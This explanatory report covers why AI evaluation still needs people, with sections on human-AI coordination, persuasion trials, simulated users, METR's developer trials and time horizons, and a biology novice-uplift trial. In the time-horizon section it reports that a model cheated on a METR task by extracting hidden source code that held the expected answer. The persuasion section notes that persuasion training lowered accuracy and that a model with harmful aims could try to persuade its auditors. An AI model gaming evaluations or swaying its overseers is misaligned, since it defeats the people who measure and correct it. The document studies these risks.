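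The cooking game Overcooked tests cooperation without competition. Two players share a small kitchen, where they fetch ingredients, cook soup and serve it. Both score less if one blocks the way or duplicates a job. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll et al., 2019) found that agents trained by self-play did very well with copies of themselves. When paired with a program that imitated people, they did significantly worse than agents designed to work with that program. The same pattern appeared with real people, though less strongly. The better agents gained mainly by adapting to their partner's actions.

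An agent doesn't always need recordings of people to learn to work well with them, as Strouse and colleagues (2021) showed in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*. They trained a group of self-play agents and saved copies of each at different stages, including early ones that were still clumsy. They then trained a new agent to work well with all of these partners. In a repeated version of the meeting game, this would be like practising with some partners who prefer the station, others who prefer the café and others who prefer the park. The new agent couldn't do well by always going to one place, so it would learn to watch where its partner goes and follow.

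When Strouse and colleagues paired their agent with people, it scored significantly higher than agents trained by ordinary self-play. It also beat agents that had trained with a model of human play, and people strongly preferred it as a partner. Cooperation with people therefore doesn't always require human training data. In a small kitchen, an agent can learn to adapt to a stranger by practicing with sufficiently varied artificial partners. The researchers still had to test the agent with people to find out whether the training had worked.

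The method fails when the artificial partners don't vary in the ways people do. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a person who dislikes onions and wants to make tomato soup. An agent trained by Strouse's method added onions anyway, which made the mixture worthless. All its practice partners had been trying to score points, so it had never trained with one that simply preferred tomatoes. The paper's remedy is to include partners with preferences that lower the score. This doesn't require recordings of people, but somebody has to think of the preferences people might have.

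Later work with diverse partners has done better still. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), 25 people played with four agents, and one of them, CoMeDi, scored higher on average in one kitchen layout than an expert human partner did. The difference was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.045).

Varied self-play probably wouldn't work for everything CICERO does. A kitchen has few sensible ways to divide the work, and a partner's movements soon reveal which one they prefer. But no realistic number of self-play runs would produce a partner who writes English. To negotiate in words, an agent has to learn the language from people, even if it can later practise strategy without them.

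### Learning what changes people's minds

Persuasion depends on people even more directly, because success means changing somebody's opinion. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement, discussed it with one of 19 language models, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared these final ratings with those of people who hadn't had a persuasive conversation.

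The researchers tried two ways of learning from earlier conversations. They trained models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive dialogues, which added 0.26 percentage points to the effect on opinion, too little to distinguish from chance. They also trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change a person's view. The language model then wrote at least 12 replies at each turn, and the reward model picked one. This added 2.32 points for two open models. For the smaller one, Llama 3.1 8B, the effect rose from about 6 to 9 points, making the model at least as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o from August 2024.

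Those 56,283 conversations amount to roughly 8,400 hours at the experiments' average of nine minutes each. Paying participants £12 an hour for that time would cost about £100,000. Since thousands of people can take part at once, a developer could gather the data within weeks.

The reward model helped stronger commercial models much less, adding 0.63 points on average. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models gave more similar replies, which left the reward model less to choose from. A simple instruction to provide facts and evidence did more, raising the effect to 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for a basic instruction to be persuasive. Tailoring arguments to the individual never added more than one point. Most of the strong models' persuasiveness therefore came from their general training, and the experiments with people mainly showed how to bring it out.

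Training on persuasion alone also harms alignment. Among the open models, the reward model reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when told to use facts, compared with 78% under other instructions. A developer could partly correct for this without people by using an AI model with web search, whose accuracy ratings correlated closely (0.84) with those of professional fact-checkers. The developer would still need people to test whether the more honest version remained persuasive.

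### AI models against expert persuaders

Several of the same researchers later compared AI models with three groups of expert persuaders, and the best in each group could win up to £1,000. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In three of the experiments, participants rated one of ten British policy proposals before and after a written conversation. The control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

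| Human persuaders | Preparation | Effect on opinion, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary participants | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | About 13 conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Topics a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters included four world champions, and they had chosen the ten topics themselves. Afterwards, 43 of them spent eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI, see how far each of their conversations had moved the other person, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Their effect rose to 9.7 points, but the improvement could be due to chance, and their effect was still 4.1 points below the AI's in the same experiment.

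The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Debaters averaged 54 words a message and took about 95 seconds to reply, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across all groups, the number of claims closely tracked the effect on opinion. False claims were about as strongly linked to persuasion as true ones.

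The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Each participant received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. A conversation with one of 18 professional canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence compared with a neutral chat, and a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21 pence.

The researchers used general-purpose models that had not been trained specifically to persuade. For the political topics, they gave the models the fact-based instruction that had worked best in the 2025 experiments. People wrote the text the models learned from, helped to identify the best instruction, and took part in the test. An automated researcher could write a thousand new instructions in an hour but would have to test the promising ones on people.

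These trials need many people because the differences between good persuaders are small. With about 1,000 conversations for each human group, the uncertainty around the AI's lead was roughly 1.5 points in either direction. Random error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so reducing that uncertainty to half a point would take about nine times as many conversations.

Researchers also have to wait to find out whether the effects last. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026. Five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect on respondents who had discussed politics had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

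The same evidence matters for alignment. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues point out that a system with harmful aims could try to persuade the people who audit it. Developers therefore need to know how persuasive a model is, even if they never train it to persuade.

### Simulated users and real ones

Developers often test conversational agents on simulated users. One widely used test, τ-bench, gives a simulated customer a goal such as booking a flight or returning an order. The agent talks to the customer and uses a company's software. An automatic check then compares the company's final records with the correct ones. A developer can run hundreds of these conversations without paying anyone to be the customer.

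In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) replaced the simulated customer with people on 18 shopping tasks. They chose three tasks from each of six difficulty levels, where the agent had succeeded with simulated customers in 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100% of five attempts. The agent's average success rate was therefore 50% with simulated customers, compared with 45.2% with participants in the United States.

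The difference between the averages is small because larger errors in both directions partly cancel out. On tasks where the agent had always failed with simulated customers, it succeeded with 30.8% of people. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time in simulation, it succeeded with 39% of people. Across all six levels of simulated success, the average gap was 15.1 points.

Part of the gap at the hardest level may be due to how the tasks were selected. An agent with a true success rate of 30.8% would still fail five times in a row about 16% of the time, so some tasks may have looked harder than they were. Task selection can't explain why the gap differed between groups of people facing the same tasks. It averaged 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent also succeeded less often with the second group,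 39.4% of the time compared with 50.6% for the first. A developer who tested only on simulated customers could miss that difference.

The choice of simulator also affects the measured success rate. On the full set of 115 shopping tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did, a large enough difference that a change of simulator could be mistaken for an improvement in the agent.

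*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reported a larger comparison, with 451 people, 31 simulators and all 165 τ-bench tasks. Simulated customers generally made the agent look better than it was. They were too cooperative and gave all the necessary information at the start. When the agent made a mistake, they tended to change course quietly where a person would have complained.

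Simulated customers were much better at predicting the agent's success rate than at predicting how satisfied people would be. With GPT-4o as the simulated customer, the predicted success rate was off by an average of 9.6 points across levels of difficulty. Groups of people differed from one another by 8.1 points, so GPT-4o was almost as good as a second group of people. HumanLike-7B, a model trained to imitate human conversation, was off by 22 points. Leading general-purpose models gave satisfaction ratings that differed from people's by 22 to 28% of the scale, compared with less than 3% between groups of people, and were usually too generous.

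Better general-purpose models alone may not solve this. Zhou and colleagues' overall measure of resemblance to people runs from 0 to 100. The best simulator scored 76.0, and people scored 92.7. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored slightly higher than the newer GPT-5.1. Training assistants to be clear, patient and helpful probably makes them worse at imitating a confused or annoyed customer. The newest models from 2026 may do better, but a developer would need another comparison with people to know.

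Both studies used simulated users for testing, but using them for training is riskier. An agent that practises only with cooperative customers gets no training in handling impatient ones. Developers can reduce the risk by using several simulators and correcting them against a sample of real conversations. Collecting a sample from a few hundred people takes days, but developers can reuse it for many rounds of automated work until the product or its users change.

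### Which skills need people, and for what

CICERO used human games of Diplomacy to learn both the language of negotiation and which moves were likely. The agents trained without human games did poorly among strong players with human habits. Training small models to persuade also used human reactions. In both cases the data either existed already or was quick to collect, so needing people didn't cause a long delay.

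Research on sharing a simple kitchen needed people only for the final test. The same was true of two-player Diplomacy, where human players served only to show how strong DORA was. It is also true of written persuasion by the strongest current models, if general training text doesn't count as human data for the skill. Customer service comes close, because most of the development can use simulated users as long as people check the result.

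A third set of skills includes face-to-face negotiation, persuasion between people who already know each other, and work that depends on years of trust. No experiment described here has shown that people must supply the training signal for these skills, or that a final test with people would be enough. CICERO planned its messages around the current turn, without accounting for how they would affect its relationships later in the game. The persuasion experiments paired strangers for about a quarter of an hour, with at most £1 at stake. A model might already have learned much of these skills from books and recorded conversations. But testing whether a client still trusts an AI negotiator after a year of dealing with it would take a year.

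## METR's developer trials and timed human baselines

To find out how much an AI tool speeds up programmers, researchers need some of the programming to happen without it. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, has run two trials comparing work with and without AI. It also pays people to do timed tasks, so that it can describe a model's ability by how long the tasks it can complete take a person. Both measurements help researchers judge how far AI could speed up AI research. Both also get harder as models improve, because many programmers no longer want to work without AI and a task that would challenge the newest models can take a person weeks.

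### Sixteen developers and 246 tasks

A *randomized controlled trial* assigns people or tasks by chance to a treatment or a control condition, so that researchers can attribute differences to the treatment. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes METR's first trial, which ran from February to June 2025. METR recruited 16 developers who contribute to large open-source projects, whose code is public. On average, the developers had worked on their projects for five years, and the projects contained 1.1 million lines of code.

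Each developer listed real bugs to fix and features to add, then forecast how long each would take with AI and without it. Only then did a simulated coin flip decide whether the developer could use AI on that task. Those who could mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, and the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers measured the change in time as

*S* = (average time with AI allowed) / (average time without AI) − 1,

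so a negative number means that AI saved time. If tasks took 2.5 hours on average without AI and two hours with it, *S* would be −20%. The researchers also used the developers' forecasts to adjust for difficulty, because a few unusually hard tasks on one side could otherwise distort the comparison.

Across 246 tasks, developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. They had expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had reduced it by 20%. Outside experts predicted even larger reductions, 39% among economists and 38% among machine learning researchers.

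Benchmarks and self-reports had both suggested that AI speeds up programmers. Most benchmark tasks are self-contained and need little knowledge of a particular project. Earlier experiments with artificial tasks had found that AI made programmers 21% or 56% faster. Studies of real work had found 14 to 51% more output, but they measured output by counting things like lines of code or *pull requests*, which are changes that a programmer submits for review. AI can raise those counts by writing longer code or splitting one job into several. METR avoided this problem by having developers define each task before the coin flip.

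The trial doesn't show that AI slows programmers in general, because the participants knew their projects unusually well and those projects had strict standards for new code. Some participants also had little practice with the tools. Only 44% had used Cursor before, and Domenic, a participant who works on Google's Chrome browser, writes that company policy barred him from using most leading AI coding tools at work. The models are also long out of date. But developers believed AI had saved them time when the researchers measured a slowdown, and that gap of 39 percentage points is still a reason to distrust surveys about newer models.

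The trial was also fairly cheap. The researchers labelled 143 hours of screen recordings, which they say covered 29% of the developers' working time, so the developers worked about 490 hours in total. At METR's rate of $150 an hour, that comes to roughly $74,000.

### Developers who won't work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and a wider range of projects. It collected more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial.

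| Developers | Period | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 in the first trial | February to June 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 who returned | From August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new recruits | From August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero, so neither clearly shows a saving. METR (2026) considers the new estimates unreliable and probably too low. Based on conversations with participants, METR thinks AI was saving developers more time by early 2026 than a year earlier, but it considers the trial only very weak evidence of how much more.

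The main problem was that developers increasingly declined to take part because they would have had to do half of their work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they were holding back some tasks for the same reason. One developer avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it.

The size of the resulting error depends on how many tasks are missing. Let *q* be the share of tasks that developers submit, weighted by how long the tasks take without AI. If AI saves a fraction *s*₁ of the time on submitted tasks and *s*₂ on withheld ones, the true saving is

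*s* = *q* × *s*₁ + (1 − *q*) × *s*₂.

If developers submit 60% of their tasks, on which AI saves 4% of the time, and AI halves the time on the other 40%, the true saving is 0.6 × 4% + 0.4 × 50%, or about 22%. That is more than five times what the trial measures. If they withhold only 10% of tasks, the true saving is 8.6%. METR's data don't show which case is closer to the truth, because the 30% to 50% is a share of developers. Nobody recorded what share of tasks they withheld, though METR believes it was a minority.

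A larger trial would narrow the confidence intervals, but it would still lack the tasks on which AI helps most. Some developers were also less likely to finish a submitted task if the coin flip ruled out AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to the no-AI condition. If people abandon the tasks that are slowest by hand, work without AI will look faster than it is. Developers who did something else while an agent was running also found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

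METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made more people refuse to take part. Higher pay might bring some of them back, but the pay needed is likely to rise as the tools improve. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their coding agents. The median answer was at least 40% of their team's members or 30% of its computing power. The question was hypothetical, but a company whose staff value the agents this much has little reason to let researchers put half of its projects in a control group.

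### Measuring without the same control group

One of several other designs METR has proposed is a shorter, more intensive experiment with higher pay. People might agree to work without AI for a few days when they would refuse to do so for several months, but the researchers would learn less about how people reorganise their work around AI over time.

Giving everyone a fixed set of tasks would stop developers from choosing which ones to submit. But it would also give up the main advantage of METR's trials over earlier experiments, which was that the tasks came from the developers' own projects.

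METR could also assign each developer to use AI for every task or for none. Nobody could then hold back individual tasks, but even more people might refuse to join. The results would also be noisier, because METR could no longer compare each developer's work with AI to the same person's work without it. With 57 developers whose typical task times differed by about 50%, the result would be uncertain by roughly 25% in either direction, so a true time saving of 20% could easily look like no saving.

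Testing models on their own needs no control group, but it doesn't show how much time a person saves by working with them.

Questionnaires and records of ordinary work also let people keep using their tools. METR has tried both since the second trial. Its publication list showed no third randomized trial of developers as of 20 November 2026. In METR's survey, 349 technical workers estimated that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR (2026) asked about value and speed separately because AI can save a lot of time on tasks that were hardly worth doing. The answers are still people's own estimates, which were badly wrong in the first trial.

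METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) explains why value and speed differ. *Uplift* is the improvement in a person's performance caused by access to an AI system. In the note's example, a programmer spends an eight-hour day writing four documents and four pull requests, each taking an hour. AI then halves the time for a pull request, so the programmer writes four documents and eight pull requests a day.

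The old day's work would now take six hours instead of eight, for an uplift of 33%. The new day's work would have taken 12 hours without AI, for an uplift of 50%. Under simplifying assumptions, the uplift in value lies between the two:

uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks.

The range widens as AI gets faster. If a pull request used to take five hours and now takes one, the uplift is 67% on the old tasks and 200% on the new ones. The gain in value is 124% by the note's formula. A trial of the tasks people choose today could therefore overstate the gain in value, even if they submitted every task. The inequality also assumes that people know how much AI speeds up each task, which the developers in the first trial evidently didn't.

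Records of ordinary work done with AI don't show how long it would have taken without AI, so that time has to be estimated. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used an AI judge to estimate it for 5,305 transcripts from seven METR technical staff. It compared those estimates with the time each person was active, counting every ten-minute period in which they typed at least one message. By this measure, the work would have taken between 1.5 and 13 times as long without AI, depending on the person.

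The study treats these figures as a rough upper limit on the real gain. In a sample of eight pull requests, one staff member would not have done about three and a half without AI, and these accounted for 47% of that person's estimated time. The judge also tended to give higher estimates than people did, and METR had checked it against only 34 human estimates. Even a correct estimate covers only the part of the day spent with the agent. Someone who works four times as fast for four hours and then spends four hours in meetings gets 2.5 times as much done that day.

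METR's trials assigned tasks one at a time, so they may understate how much AI helps people who run several agents in parallel. In the transcripts, the person with the highest figure ran more than two main agents at once on average, while the others mostly ran one.

Another method is to compare a company's current rate of progress with its earlier rate. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. METR estimated that by October 2026 the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but stressed that this figure is very uncertain. In informal polls, employees had estimated their own speedup at up to 12 times, which METR considered very weak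 evidence.

This method measures research progress more directly than timing individual tasks does. But many things at the company changed at once, so METR had to examine the data to rule out other causes, such as faster growth in computing power. Outsiders can't repeat the analysis, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

### Why time horizons need people

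METR's best-known measurement tests models working alone, but it still depends on people. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task that it completes half the time, where length means how long the task takes a person. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes, METR runs each model about eight times on each of a large set of tasks, mostly in software and machine learning. It then fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

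*P*(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*),

where *t* is the human time for a task, *h* is the model's time horizon, and *b* is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of four hours and *b* = 1, a model would complete 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks.

A computer can measure the success rate, but *t* has to come from a human baseline, so METR pays skilled people to attempt the tasks and records how long they take. People made more than 800 timed attempts at the original set of tasks, published in March 2025. These attempts took about 2,500 hours in total, five times the working time in the first developer trial.

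The baseline times depend on who attempts the tasks and which attempts count. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* points out that people could give up, that they usually had at most eight hours in practice, and that METR averaged only the successful attempts. If two people finish after four and seven hours and a third gives up after eight, the recorded time is 5.5 hours, although the task is clearly harder than that for a typical person. Leaving out the failed attempts makes hard tasks look too short and lowers the measured time horizon of a model that can do them.

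The error can also go in the other direction, because a contractor seeing code for the first time may need much longer than the programmer who maintains it. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that METR's baselines come from a very small and biased sample of people, and that its tasks are too unlike real work. These problems affect the length of a horizon more than its growth, provided METR uses similar people and methods for short and long tasks.

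### A horizon that doubles every four months

METR has timed people on few of its long tasks. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) expanded its task set from 170 to 228 and raised the number of tasks that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Only five of those 31 had timed human baselines, and METR estimated the times for the other 26.

Even the new set soon had too few difficult tasks. To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks the model fails as well as tasks it completes. Claude Opus 4.6 completed some of the hardest tasks, and Understanding AI reports that the confidence interval for its horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. By spring, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) was describing the set as nearly saturated.

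In the January data, horizons had doubled about every four months since 2023, and every three months since 2024. If a model has a 16-hour horizon and the doubling takes four months, the horizon after *m* months is

*H*(*m*) = 16 × 2^(*m*/4) hours.

The work needed to time people on tasks of that length grows at the same rate:

| Months from now | Time horizon | One person working 40 hours a week | Three attempts at $150 an hour |
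|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 hours | 2 days | $7,200 |
| 12 | 128 hours | About 3 weeks | $58,000 |
| 24 | 1,024 hours | About 6 months | $461,000 |

These costs are for a single task, and METR needs dozens. A large AI company could afford that, but spending more wouldn't shorten any one attempt. Three people can work in parallel and finish in six months, during which the horizon would nearly triple. Splitting the task among a team would be quicker, but the result would depend on how easily the work can be divided.

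A developer trial has to start again whenever the tools change, but METR can reduce the delay for human baselines by collecting them in advance, since they don't depend on the model and can be reused for every later one. METR then has to predict months ahead which tasks will still be difficult for models, and pay people to do them before it knows whether it was right.

Growth may now be slightly faster than the table assumes. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a week of work, and that horizons double every 3.6 months. At that rate, a 40-hour horizon would reach about 400 hours in a year.

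Measuring the models themselves has also become harder. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how METR treated the model's attempts to cheat. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

### Replacing the stopwatch

The cheapest alternative to a six-month baseline is to estimate how long the task would take a person. METR already does this for most long tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, its November update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes an appendix on estimating difficulty. In the transcript study, the AI judge's estimates were typically within a factor of two or three of people's own estimates. If every estimate were double the true time, the horizon would also be doubled, an error equal to four months of progress, but the growth rate would stay the same. If estimates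 become less accurate as tasks get longer, however, the trend could be wrong, and METR would need some real baselines to find out.

In MirrorCode, a test that METR helped to develop, AI agents have to rebuild existing programs, tasks that would take a person weeks. In early results from April 2026, METR reported that agents had rebuilt a program with 16,000 lines of code. Such tasks can be very long and still be easy to score, because a computer can compare the copy's behaviour with the original's. But copying a finished program leaves out much of a programmer's job, such as deciding what the program should do. METR cautions that these tasks may not represent software engineering in general.

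Researchers can also use work that people have already done for other reasons. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how METR used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. In about two years, volunteers made 82 improvements that cut the training time from 45 minutes to under two minutes. METR interviewed two leading contributors and had an AI model estimate the effort behind each improvement. Both methods gave an estimate of about 16 hours of work per 1% gain in speed, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

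METR then calculated each AI agent's *expenditure horizon*, the budget at which the agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value only below that budget. The six models tested had horizons between $0 and $3,300. Because the volunteers' work was publicly recorded in detail, nobody had to repeat it. However, few research problems have such a record, and METR calls its estimate of human effort very uncertain.

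None of these methods shows whether models do as well on ordinary work as on tasks that a program can score. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that METR's horizons greatly overstate the length of real research tasks that AI can complete. OpenAI's internal figures partly support him. In the autumn of 2026, its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. By METR's definition, that suggests a horizon of a few hours at most, far below a work week. The comparison is inexact because, as OpenAI warns, its staff may have changed which tasks they hand over as the agents improved. If they now hand over harder ones, the success rate would understate the agents' progress.

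METR's November update added more open-ended tasks, some of which need human judges. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its own researchers score the designs, none of which they considered useful. Using AI judges for such scoring would be risky for now, because models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments in another of the new tests.

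## A laboratory trial with 153 novices: evidence that arrived after newer models

AI models can answer many questions about laboratory biology better than specialists can, but that doesn't show that a beginner could use the answers in a laboratory. This matters because some skills used in medical research could also help someone make a biological weapon. To find out, researchers have to put beginners in a laboratory and wait while they learn. The largest such trial lasted eight weeks, and AI companies had released newer models before its results appeared.

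### Thirty-nine sessions at the bench

Active Site, a non-profit that measures AI's abilities in biology, ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from 26 June to 22 August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports on 153 participants, mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 to work with AI and the internet, and 76 to work with the internet alone. The trial had 39 four-hour sessions. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that screen for dangerous requests.

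Participants worked on five basic molecular biology tasks, using low-risk materials. Staff taught them laboratory safety and how to use AI, but no biology. Three of the tasks formed a core sequence that stood in for the work of making a virus, and the trial mainly measured how many participants completed all three.

Four people in the AI group did (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%), a difference that was not statistically significant. The AI group did better on four of the five separate tasks. Its clearest lead was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. AI users also succeeded at this task about six days sooner.

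Because so few people completed the core sequence, Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all five tasks. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than a planned one. They also divided the work into 22 steps and found that the completion rate was higher in the AI group for 21 of them. This suggests that AI helped beginners get further, although the 21 results aren't independent, because the same people went through one step after another.

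### Why the trial was too small

A difference can fail to reach statistical significance because AI has no effect or because the trial is too small to detect one. For the core sequence, the AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. Three more successes would have raised the AI group's rate to 9.1%, above the internet group's.

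If *p* is the success rate without AI and *q* the rate with it, the number of people needed in each group is about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.842)² × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] / (*q* − *p*)².

The number 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level for a test that looks for a change in either direction, and 0.842 again corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a change.

| Outcome | Without AI | With AI | People needed per group |
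|---|---|---|---|
| Core sequence, rates assumed before the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% | 66 |
| Core sequence, observed rate doubled | 6.6% | 13.2% | 320 |
| Core sequence, observed rate times 1.4 | 6.6% | 9.24% | 1,640 |
| Growing cells, observed rate times 1.4 | 55.3% | 77.4% | 68 |

Hong and colleagues planned for a 90% chance of detecting the change in the first row, using a one-sided test, which looks only for improvement. This required about 75 people per group, but the core sequence turned out to be much harder than their pilot tests suggested. Even with the one-sided test, detecting a rise from 6.6% to 9.24% would take about 1,290 people per group, because successes were so rare. Tests of self-driving cars have the same problem with rare deaths.

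The two groups of 1,640 participants each would need 22 rounds of the trial in the same laboratory, which would take more than three years. Twenty-two laboratories working at the same time could finish in eight weeks. In a post for METR (2026), one of the trial's researchers estimates that it cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. At that rate the larger trial would cost $41 million, though the actual cost should be lower because most of the costs are fixed. The researcher thinks skilled staff are harder to find than money.

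*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues, after a pilot with volunteers, that such studies should describe how AI changes people's behaviour rather than aim for statistical power, because regulators don't currently need a single yes or no. Such descriptions can explain why beginners get stuck. But a company deciding how strong its safeguards should be also needs to know whether AI raises success by a few percentage points or by thirty, and it can't estimate that from detailed descriptions of a dozen people.

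### Eight months from start to result

Hong and colleagues dated their paper 18 February 2026, almost eight months after the first session and 26 weeks after the last. Only the eight weeks in the laboratory were unavoidable. Faster analysis and writing, perhaps with AI help, could have cut much of the remaining delay.

Even if the results had been available on the trial's final day, they would have come too late for some decisions. According to METR, companies typically plan to release a model within days or a few weeks of finishing its training. Companies also released new models during the trial. Participants in the AI group got access to OpenAI's GPT-5 on 7 August and to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the trial ended, so the trial tested a changing mixture of models.

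METR's time horizons give a rough idea of how far models advanced before publication. They were doubling every three to four months, so over eight months they would have grown to between four and six times their starting length. But they mostly measure software work, and nobody has shown that models' help with laboratory work improves at the same rate.

A result about old models can still be useful, depending on what was found. If the trial had found that AI greatly helped beginners, decision-makers could reasonably have assumed that newer models would help at least as much. The trial instead found a small effect in mid-2025. That finding goes out of date much faster, because it can't rule out a large effect in 2026. The internet group's success rate should stay useful longer, since it doesn't depend on which AI models exist. Before the trial, experts disagreed widely about how much a beginner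 could do even without AI.

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters, including virologists and biosecurity experts, to predict the trial's result. The median forecast was that 12% of novices would complete the core sequence without AI and 27% with it, far above the true rates. The virologists overestimated most, at 30% and 40%.

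The forecasters also estimated the risk that people would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. Of the 65 who answered again after learning the result, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the range of estimates narrowed considerably. The trial may not be the only reason for the narrowing, because the forecasters had also seen one another's answers.

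Late evidence is most useful for decisions that a company can reverse. If a trial shows that a model on a company's own servers is more dangerous than expected, the company can strengthen its safeguards. It can't do that for a model whose files people have downloaded. The METR post therefore argues for periodic trials only when a company can still correct a release and the risk in the meantime is tolerable.

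### A fourfold gain on a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect on biology work done on a computer. The study gave 57 beginners problems from eight sets of questions and tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Beginners with AI also outperformed experts on three of the four sets that experts had attempted. The 4.16 figure may not be typical, since the paper also describes a roughly fourfold rise on one set as its most extreme case.

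Better models don't explain the difference from the laboratory trial, because both studies used models of the same generation, including o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4. Safeguards don't explain it either, because the laboratory participants faced fewer of them.

The difference between the tasks is a better explanation. When the outcome is a written answer, a beginner can succeed by copying what the model writes. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often scored higher than beginners using them. In a laboratory, the beginner has to carry out the instructions, judge whether the result looks right and notice when the advice was wrong. Hong and colleagues found that participants got usable instructions for growing cells, but that models often recommended the wrong materials for a DNA assembly task. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI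 model, perhaps because a video can show hand movements.

Help with one task also has a limited effect when a person must complete several in sequence. Suppose there are three independent stages, and AI raises the chance of completing the first from 55% to 69% but doesn't help with the other two. The chance of completing all three rises by only about a quarter of its original value. If a model gives excellent advice on two stages but can't help with the hardest, its average score on written questions may be high while few beginners finish.

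Participants may also have used the models less effectively than they could have. Two fifths of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph could help a model diagnose a problem. But participants who used AI more, or uploaded more images, were not clearly more successful at growing cells. The trial measured what beginners achieved with models after four hours of training, which may be less than a determined person could achieve over a year.

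### Contamination, compliance and blinding

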